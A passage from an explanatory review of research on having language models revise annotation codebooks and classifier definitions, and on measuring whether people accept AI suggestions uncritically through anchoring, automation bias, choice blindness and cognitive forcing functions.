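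The claim that the method shortens "months of codebook revision to days" therefore goes further than the evidence. Three hours of labelling were enough to write down an understanding that was already settled, but it is unclear whether they would have been enough to reach it. While developing the January codebook, the experts initially disagreed on 336 of 825 utterances, or 41%. He and colleagues tried to imitate the discussions that followed by giving two copies of GPT-4o the experts' opposing labels and letting them debate. The copies reached the experts' eventual answer about half the time, though a current model might do better.

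He and colleagues acknowledge that faster revision could leave experts with less time to learn from their data. They point out that this doesn't affect the comparison between the three workflows, since the same experienced people did all three, but experience may help with some workflows more than others. Someone who has already thought through the difference between restating and revoicing can label a case and give a good reason in three minutes. A newcomer, or the moderator who has never considered whether politicians count, might give a different reason each time.

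Surprisingly, three hours of labelling beat a codebook that the same people had spent months refining. One possible reason is that they never wrote down much of what they had learned. *When F1 Is Not Enough* gives an example from a codebook that sorts statements about European summits by who receives credit or blame. The original coders, who had trained together, reached an agreement of 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance, while independent coders who had only the published text reached about 0.43.

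Another possibility is that the experts wrote for human readers, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for other models. He and colleagues raise this, and warn that a codebook tuned for models may be harder for people to use. They did not give the competing codebooks to new human coders, or try using the labelled cases to revise the July codebook instead of the January one. Either test would help show whether the labelling exercise produced better rules or only wording that models follow more easily.

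The test set may also have been slightly unfair to the July codebook. Once the experts agreed on a label, they didn't revisit it when their rules changed, so some labels may reflect older rules. This would also disadvantage the codebook from the labelling exercise, because the experts gave their reasons after July.

### Effort and new distinctions

Both experts rated the workflows on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Their average ratings, with the average time and number of words each expert wrote or changed, were:

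| | Reviewing text | Answering questions | Labelling cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time (hours) | 0.9 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Words | 758 | 2,133 | 1,658 |
| Required substantial mental effort | 5.0 | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| Let me express what I already knew | 4.0 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Helped me notice new distinctions | 5.0 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Will help a model label accurately | 5.0 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Liked it overall | 6.5 | 7.0 | 5.5 |

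Labelling worked best for expressing existing knowledge and also produced the most accurate codebook, which fits with the experts having already made up their minds. Answering questions was exhausting but did the most to bring up distinctions the experts hadn't considered, even after 300 hours of work. One expert was "amazed at how deeply the questions made me think" despite having helped to write the codebook.

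This suggests that the moderator could label cases if she knows her rules but hasn't written them down, and answer questions if she is still deciding, but the evidence is thin. One expert gave all three workflows a 7 for noticing new distinctions, so the differences in that row come entirely from the other expert, who gave 3, 7 and 4. The order also matters because the experts answered questions about 12 labels a week or two before they labelled cases from the same 12. Any distinction they noticed while answering questions was no longer new when they labelled cases.

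The ratings also predicted accuracy poorly. The experts expected answering questions to help a model most and liked labelling least, but labelling led to the highest accuracy.

### Learning rules from labels alone

The labelling exercise collected both labels and reasons, and He and colleagues didn't test how well the labels would have worked alone. Other researchers have used gold labels (trusted human judgments treated as the correct answers) to revise guidelines without asking anyone to explain the labels.

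Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026), in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, worked on a related task, in which a model marks the names of diseases, chemicals and genes in medical abstracts. They started with guidelines that experts had written for human annotators, and used just ten labelled documents to revise them. In each round:

1. A model marks the ten documents, and a program compares its marks with the gold labels.
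2. The program groups the mistakes by type and picks the most common group.
3. The model compares those mistakes with similar cases it got right, and describes what separates them.
4. It turns the description into one general rule with a condition and an exception, then adds the rule to the guidelines.
5. It marks the documents again. The process stops if the score reaches a target or fails to improve, and a revision that doesn't help is discarded.

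Kim and colleagues then tested the guidelines on 100 other documents from each of three collections. GPT-5 achieved these F1 scores:

| Collection | No guidelines | Original guidelines | Revised guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI Disease | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| BC5CDR (chemicals and diseases) | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| BioRED (several types of name) | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

Revising the guidelines raised scores by between 0.01 and 0.03 for Gemini and DeepSeek. The gains were statistically significant for Gemini on all three collections, for GPT-5 only on BioRED, and for DeepSeek on none. The original guidelines had already produced a far larger improvement on NCBI Disease, leaving less room for further gains.

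GPT-5 had been overlooking conditions that appeared in lists of a patient's features, such as "microcephaly" and "short stature". One of the new rules addressed such lists and cut these omissions in the ten documents from seven to one. But it also led the model to mark "copper accumulation" as a disease, which it had correctly left unmarked before.

More labels can make up for a very brief starting definition. *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise* (2025) describes a similar loop with 200 human-scored essays. The model started from a single sentence asking for a rating from 1 to 6, and its revised rubrics agreed with human scores at least as well as a detailed human-written rubric did.

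But rules drawn from labels inherit the views of whoever supplied them. Yuan, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CALICO*, had a model extract rules from the labels of two trained coders, who had separately judged how people confide in AI companions. The revised prompts raised accuracy on held-out labels by an average of 13.0 percentage points for one coder and 7.4 for the other. On the question of how intimate a message was, the two coders had agreed only 34.8% of the time, so Yuan and colleagues tested each coder's prompt against both sets of labels:

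| Rules drawn from | Accuracy against coder A (%) | Accuracy against coder B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A's labels | 75.2 | 41.0 |
| Coder B's labels | 51.4 | 71.4 |

The comparison used only 35 messages, but the contrast is large. Each prompt had picked up one person's idea of intimacy. If the rules had merely made a vague codebook clearer, both prompts should have done about equally well against both coders. Matching one person's judgement is ideal for a moderator who works alone, but in a newsroom with three moderators, somebody has to settle their differences before a model extracts rules, or the filter will enforce the views of whoever did the labelling. The tutoring experts had settled most of their differences in weekly discussions. In case any remained, He and colleagues told the model to record conflicting reasons in the codebook entry rather than silently choose between them.

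A gold label can also be wrong or have no good justification, so in the audit in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, a researcher reads five to ten examples of each common type of mistake before any revision to the codebook. The researcher decides whether the model misapplied a clear rule, the human label was faulty, the codebook was unclear, or the case needs a rule that the codebook's underlying concept doesn't determine. Only an unclear codebook leads to a revision, and only if the same fault recurs in most of the examples.

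In the codebook for political violence in Pakistan, this process gave the catch-all category "other" definite conditions and added a requirement of deliberate targeting to the faulty clarification about assassinations. On 1,045 held-out reports, F1 rose from 0.43 to 0.54 for "other" and from 0.73 to 0.77 for riots, although the riots entry had not changed. The model also did badly on government attacks on civilians, but the researchers left that entry alone because they had found nearly identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses, some labelled as attacks on civilians and others as attacks on fighters. An automatic loop would have searched for a rule to explain the difference.

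Some of these cases may never have a single right label. Nakamura and colleagues propose counting all the doubtful texts first as out of scope and then as in scope, and reporting the two results as a range. If 60 of 1,000 comments are clearly personal attacks and 40 are doubtful, the share of attacks lies between 6% and 10%. This helps a researcher estimate how common attacks are, but a moderator still has to decide whether to keep or remove each of the 40 doubtful comments.

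A revision that helps one model may hurt another. When the researchers changed the codebook on European summits to correct the mistakes of one model, Gemma, its F1 for the category of shared credit rose by 0.044, but that of another model, Llama, fell by 0.029. Anyone who revises a definition this way should test it on the model that will run the filter, and test it again after switching models.

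## Whether users accept suggestions uncritically

Counting clicks on "accept" doesn't show how often people approve suggestions without scrutiny, so researchers need a better measure. A moderator who accepts a proposed rule may have tested it against comments she remembers, or may just have thought it sounded sensible, and the tool records the same click either way.

### Good and bad reasons to agree

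Suppose a tool suggests 20 rules to a newspaper's moderator, and two of them are wrong for that newspaper. A careful moderator would reject only those two, while a careless one might accept them and reject two good rules for being long. Both would accept 18 rules, so the acceptance rate doesn't show which moderator was careful. A high rate may only mean that the suggestions were good.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on how people use advice from AI systems. It distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behavior. Reliance is appropriate only if people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. The tendency to rely on automated advice whether or not it is correct is called automation bias.

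To measure this, a researcher needs the person's decision before the advice, the advice itself and the final decision. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) names the possible outcomes when the first decision and the advice differ:

| First decision | Advice | Person keeps the decision | Person changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

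Each row gives a ratio, the share of cases in that row where the person ended up right. Suppose the moderator judges 50 comments and then sees the filter's labels. On ten comments she is right and the filter is wrong, and she keeps her decision on six, which gives a ratio of 0.6. On five she is wrong and the filter is right, and she changes her decision on four, which gives 0.8. She and the filter agree on the other 35, so those comments give no information about her reliance on it.

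This works well for a medical test, where somebody can check the answer, but the right label for a comment is whatever the moderator, on reflection, wants it to be. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) points out that overreliance is harder to detect in areas without a clear benchmark. For a classifier's definition, that leaves three less direct signs of overreliance.

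- **Accepted faults.** Some suggestions are wrong by the user's own account. If her notes say that mocking a politician's work is fine, and she approves a rule against mocking any named person, she has missed a contradiction.
- **Convergence.** If ten moderators at very different newspapers all end up with nearly the same definition, the tool may have supplied it. Some overlap is natural, since few papers want threats, so the comparison should be with ten definitions written unaided.
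- **Disowned rules.** A month later, she may read a rule in her definition and say she never wanted it. People also go off rules they wrote themselves, so what counts is whether she disowns the accepted ones more often.

### A standard that moves

Anchoring is when a person's judgment shifts towards a suggestion they saw first. It is a special problem here because the person who might be anchored also supplies the labels used to score the classifier.

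Say that the moderator labels 100 comments before opening the tool and counts 30 of them as attacks. Her first filter flags 30 comments, 18 of them correctly. A shorter way to write F1 is

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (flagged comments + in-scope comments)

so the first filter scores 36/60, or 0.60.

The tool then proposes "Remove sarcasm aimed at a named person", and she accepts. Her 100 comments include ten sarcastic ones about ministers, which she had marked "keep" and her first filter had not flagged. The new filter flags 40 comments: 20 of her original 30 attacks, the ten sarcastic comments and ten harmless ones. She then relabels the 100 comments, this time counting the sarcastic ones as attacks, which brings her total to 40. Now 30 of the new filter's 40 flags are correct, and it scores 60/80, or 0.75.

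The apparent rise in her F1 from 0.60 to 0.75 comes entirely from ten changed labels. Measured against her original labels, the new filter scores 40/70, or 0.57, which is slightly worse than the old one.

She may have realised that she had been too lenient about sarcasm, in which case the tool clarified her idea and 0.75 is the fairer score. Or the rule may have been fresh in her mind when she labelled the comments. A third set of labels would help distinguish these explanations. Six weeks later, she labels the comments again without using the tool or seeing her definition, and with new comments mixed in so that she can't rely on memory. The table gives both filters' F1 scores against each set of labels, with two possible results for the third.

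| Labels used for scoring | Attacks | Old filter | New filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 30 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Just after | 40 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Six weeks later, nine sarcastic comments still "remove" | 39 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Six weeks later, only two still "remove" | 32 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

If nine of the ten labels last, the suggestion probably clarified what the user wanted. If eight of them change back, its effect was mostly temporary, and the new filter is barely better than the old one.

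Some labels would change even without the tool. The experts in the study by Kulesza and colleagues disagreed with about 18% of their own labels after four weeks, so ten changes in 100 are unremarkable unless nearly all of them go the same way. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that when annotators scored texts for subjectivity a second time, their scores changed even on the control texts, where they had agreed closely the first time, though mostly by no more than 25 points. A proper test therefore needs a second group that labels at the same three times without the tool.

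Even a lasting change doesn't prove that a suggestion clarified what someone already thought, because it can also change their mind for good. Assigning suggestions at random would be a more convincing test. Half the moderators would get a rule that removes sarcasm, and the other half an equally well-written rule that allows it. If the suggestion only prompts people to think, both groups should end up with a similar mix of views. If their later labels follow the rule they were given, the opinion came from the tool.

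The user studies of specification tools fall well short of testing whether users accept suggestions uncritically. Lee and Kahng collected held-out labels only after each session, the Promptimizer study collected them only beforehand, and the check on GATE compared group averages.

### Labels that follow the model

The best measurement of how people's standards shift comes from ordinary labelling. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 410 people recruited online. The main task used 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about COVID-19, with 20 possible labels, such as mistrust of vaccines or stress and fear. Five people labelled each excerpt. Some participants worked without help, while others saw GPT-4's labels as a list of tags, as a list marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

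The table gives the share of GPT-4's labels that the human annotators also chose, depending on how many of the five had to agree.

| Annotators who had to agree | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover all three ways of presenting the suggestions, so telling people that the tags came from AI did not stop them from accepting the tags uncritically. People agreed unanimously with GPT-4 most often when the form highlighted GPT-4's labels in advance.

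Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 using each set of human labels as the ground truth. GPT-4's answers were the same both times, but its average F1 was 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its tags. Llama 3.1's score likewise rose from 0.44 to 0.79. Lee and Kahng's full system beat the plain editor by 0.13, so even a much smaller shift in their participants' labels could account for part of that gain.

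The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude from the conversations. Without help, annotators found four excerpts in which someone based a decision about vaccination on data, but with GPT-4's tags they found 19.

Some of this may not be error. The annotators who worked alone agreed with one another only weakly to moderately, and anyone scanning a list of 20 labels will overlook some, so a tag can remind people of a label that applies. Nobody labelled the same excerpts before and after seeing the tags, so the experiment can't show how much was reminding and how much was anchoring. The annotators' own impressions are little help in separating the two. Those with suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they did no better on the questions that checked basic understanding.

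Experts may be harder to sway than crowd workers, but a small study, *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), gives little reassurance. Four policy experts analysed interviews about AI policy in India. In the first stage, two listed topics unaided, and the other two started with 22 topics proposed by GPT-4. The unaided pair agreed on 27 topics and the assisted pair on 12. Like EvalGen's users, the assisted pair spent most of their effort trimming and grouping the suggestions.

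All four experts then settled on a final list of 20 topics, five of which GPT-4's list had missed completely. Choi and colleagues describe the missing topics as fairly rare. Most were, but one of them, advocacy by civil society, accounted for 16.4% of topic coverage in the first set of interviews. A moderator who starts from a proposed list could overlook a rule that covers a similar share of cases.

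In the second stage, each expert assigned the agreed topics to the paragraphs of one interview without help and of another while seeing GPT-4's labels. GPT-4's precision was 44% and its recall 58% when measured against the experts' unaided work, compared with 71% and 80% when measured against their assisted work. The experts also worked more than twice as fast with the suggestions, at 225 words a minute instead of 96. The crowd workers in the larger experiment had saved no time, although they also had to rate each set of tags.

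### Mistakes planted on purpose

Nobody seems to have hidden a faulty criterion in a proposed classifier definition and counted how many users accepted it. The experiment would be inexpensive and very informative. The closest large study planted faulty labels instead.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each screen gave a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, which let them choose the mistakes. They scored the last seven of ten tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

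People caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of mistakes that broke one of the written rules for what counts as a valid figure, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Each percentage comes from only one or two tables, so the exact values mean little, but the gap is large. A bad rule in a moderator's definition would be the kind of mistake people usually missed, because she has to think about what the rule means to see that it is wrong.

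Neither a bonus for the most accurate tenth of people nor starting with three wrong suggestions in a row had a consistent effect on how careful people were. Attitudes to AI mattered more. People who were sceptical of it missed fewer mistakes and were more accurate overall, although they also changed more figures that were already right. This suggests asking a sceptical colleague to read the definition, ideally one who wasn't there when the tool proposed it.

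### People who preferred the model's version

Results are more favorable in studies where users rate suggestions. In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues, 2026), 26 students and professionals each wrote five requirements for a new programming tool. GPT-4o then rewrote all 130, using what each person had said about their background. Participants compared each revision with their original for clarity, reasoning and how well it expressed what they meant.

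The typical rating was "better" on every measure. In 43% of cases, participants said the revision had added something important they had left out, and in 35% they said it helped them understand their own requirement. They reported mistakes in seven of the 130 revisions.

Having people write first was a good choice because it left a record of what they wrote unaided, which the EvalGen study mostly lacked. But the 43% is hard to interpret. Someone who reads a sensible addition and thinks "yes, I wanted that" may have recalled a real need or may just find the addition appealing. Participants also knew that the revisions came from AI. Ratings can show that people recognise themselves in a text and are willing to endorse it, but not that they would have rejected a different one. Testing that would have required some revisions with a plausible but unwanted addition.

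Such a test might find that less experienced users miss mistakes. The ten participants who had more experience with programming tools reported mistakes in six of their 50 revisions (12%), while the other 16 reported one in 80. It seems likelier that the less experienced group missed some mistakes than that GPT-4o made fewer for them. At the same 12% rate, their revisions would have contained about ten mistakes. Mircea and colleagues attribute the difference to experienced people being more sensitive to errors, and they stress that they measured only perceived quality.

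Participants also rated revisions as worse more often on matching their intent than on clarity or reasoning, and nine comments mentioned a loss of meaning or focus. A change of meaning can be hard to notice in a polished rule, as Sharma and colleagues found when a model's more elaborate criteria reduced agreement with human graders.

### Looking at the comments first

One precaution is to have people examine the raw material before they see any suggestion. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of order with 278 people and four products, including a camera and a dog leash. Everyone read the seller's description first, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or some of the reviews themselves, then the other, and rated the product after each step.

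The AI summary swayed people more when it came before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. People consistently called the reviews more helpful, even though the summary sometimes affected their ratings more, so asking users whether a suggestion influenced them is unlikely to show whether it did. The task was buying a dog leash for an imaginary friend, which is very different from defining a personal attack. Still, the result supports reading 20 real comments before opening a list of proposed rules, as one EvalGen user recommended.

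People who make a decision before seeing a suggestion can still be influenced by it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first on their own and then with an AI recommendation. Their final answers gave roughly equal weight to their initial estimate and the recommendation, so an expert who first said 40% and then saw a recommendation of 60% would typically have ended up near 50%. This happened whether the recommendation improved the estimate or made it worse, and the effect was stronger under time pressure. The main benefit of deciding first may be that it leaves a record of the initial answer, which shows how far the final answer moved.

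Hiding the model's labels keeps them from anchoring people's judgments. The tutoring experts labelled their disputed cases this way, although nobody tested how much it helped. The results of Schroeder and colleagues are better evidence for hiding labels, since people who saw no tags agreed with GPT-4 half as often. Hiding labels slows the work where suggestions would speed it up, as they did for the policy experts. But a moderator can hide the labels only on the comments she will use for scoring and see them on the rest.

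### Making people stop and think

Cognitive forcing functions are features that interrupt people to make them think before accepting advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is the classic test of them. The 199 participants in its analysis chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals and replaced it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI gave them advice that was right three times out of four.

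Some people saw the advice immediately with an explanation, in some cases with a warning when the AI was unsure. Others met one of three obstacles: they had to click to see the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first. A further group had no AI. The results for choosing which ingredient to replace were:

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
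| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |
| "The system was complex" (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The obstacles clearly helped, and none of the three worked significantly better than the others. But people still followed wrong advice about half the time, and those with no AI did far better on the same meals. Explanations alone did little to prevent people from following wrong advice. Participants also tended to prefer and trust the system more if they did badly on the meals where it was wrong, which is a problem for judging a specification tool by how much its users like it.

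Later tests are less encouraging. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested plans, which are closer to a written definition than the single decisions tested earlier. GPT-4o produced a plan and a draft for each of five writing tasks. The researchers put a wrong step in one plan, left a step out of another and added irrelevant steps to a third. The 214 participants had to say whether the work was ready and what was wrong with it.

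One group of participants first picked a step and identified an assumption behind it. Another picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed". Participants who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work significantly less often than those who asked "what if", but not significantly less often than those who only clicked "Proceed". Doing both didn't help further. Participants still thought the "what if" questions were more helpful.

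The experiment's statistical model is also hard to reconcile with its raw results. The assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback in the raw results but the least accurate in the model, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks. The model also makes the tasks with planted faults look easier than the others, although the raw results show they were harder. Perhaps the coding of right and wrong answers was reversed. Until Ghosh and colleagues clear this up, their experiment is weak evidence that questions about assumptions are better than no questions.

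The idea is still attractive for definitions because a rule's assumptions are often easier to judge than the rule itself. The rule "Remove comments about a politician's family" sounds decent, but it assumes that the family stays out of politics. A moderator who states that assumption may remember the minister whose husband is running her campaign. In the experiment, this kind of question didn't significantly increase the effort people reported, so it takes little extra effort to try.

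More friction isn't always better. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing functions made automation bias worse, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians, who see so many warnings that they stop paying attention. Among the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven reported that an intervention made reliance more appropriate, five reported that it made reliance less appropriate, and six found no clear effect. Nearly all the participants were novices.

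### Asking for a reason

A tool could require a written reason for every accepted rule, but people produce reasons easily, so a reason wouldn't prove that the user had thought about the rule. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two chatbot answers and explain each choice. Four times per person, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected answer under a heading that presented it as their choice. People didn't object in 91% of these 200 cases.

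One participant chose a reasonable answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star. The next page presented the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, as the participant's choice, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Psychologists call this failure to notice the switch choice blindness. Some explanations matched the original choice instead, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the switch at some point. The answers also concerned topics that few people feel strongly about. A moderator who has argued with readers for years would surely notice more often if a tool reversed one of her rules, but perhaps not if it were the twentieth rule on a list.

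A user's reason for accepting a suggested rule shows that they can defend it, but not that they chose it. The reason is more useful if it must include something the tool didn't supply, such as a real comment the rule should remove and a similar one it should leave up. A user who can't think of either probably hasn't understood the rule they are approving.

In the emissions experiment, half the participants had to type the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and they rejected fewer suggestions, whether right or wrong, than the other half. Beck and colleagues present this as a warning, although accuracy didn't fall and was slightly higher in the raw results (68% against 66%), because these participants also rejected fewer correct figures. For a list of proposed rules, the lesson is still that accepting a rule should take at least as much work as rejecting it. Many tools instead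 let users accept a rule with one click but give them a text box to fill in if they disagree.

### Showing what a rule would do

The tool could also run each proposed rule on old comments before the moderator decides whether to accept it. If she is considering "Remove sarcasm aimed at a named person", she might learn that the rule would remove 14 comments from last week that her filter now keeps, including "Congratulations to the finance minister on another year of achieving nothing." She would then have a particular comment to decide about, as she does with an invented test case.

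There is little direct evidence for this. Lee and Kahng's system shows old and new decisions side by side, but they tested this feature only in combination with others. The iRULER experiment by Bai and colleagues comes closest, since its users could ask why their rubric had received its score. Their rubrics scored higher without taking significantly longer to write, and they became more confident about designing rubrics. People who saw scores without explanations often rated their tool below one that gave only general comments. However, higher scores don't show that users changed their decisions, and greater confidence is weak evidence because the annotators who followed GPT-4's tags had become more confident too.

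Users' judgment of a rule also depends on which comments the tool shows them. If it shows only the worst insults that a rule would catch, almost any rule will look good. A random sample of the comments whose label would change is fairer, and it should include both comments the filter would start removing and comments it would stop removing.

At 15 seconds a comment, labelling 100 comments before, after and six weeks later would take the moderator an hour and a quarter, longer than most sessions in the user studies. She may not need the full procedure. Reading a few comments first and keeping the filter's labels off her test set take very little time, and she can save the slower checks for rules that would change many decisions.

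She could also use planted mistakes to check her own reviewing. Before she reviews a list of 12 proposed rules, a colleague could replace two of them with rules that contradict the paper's policy, and tell her afterwards which two. If she approved both, she should reread the other ten.
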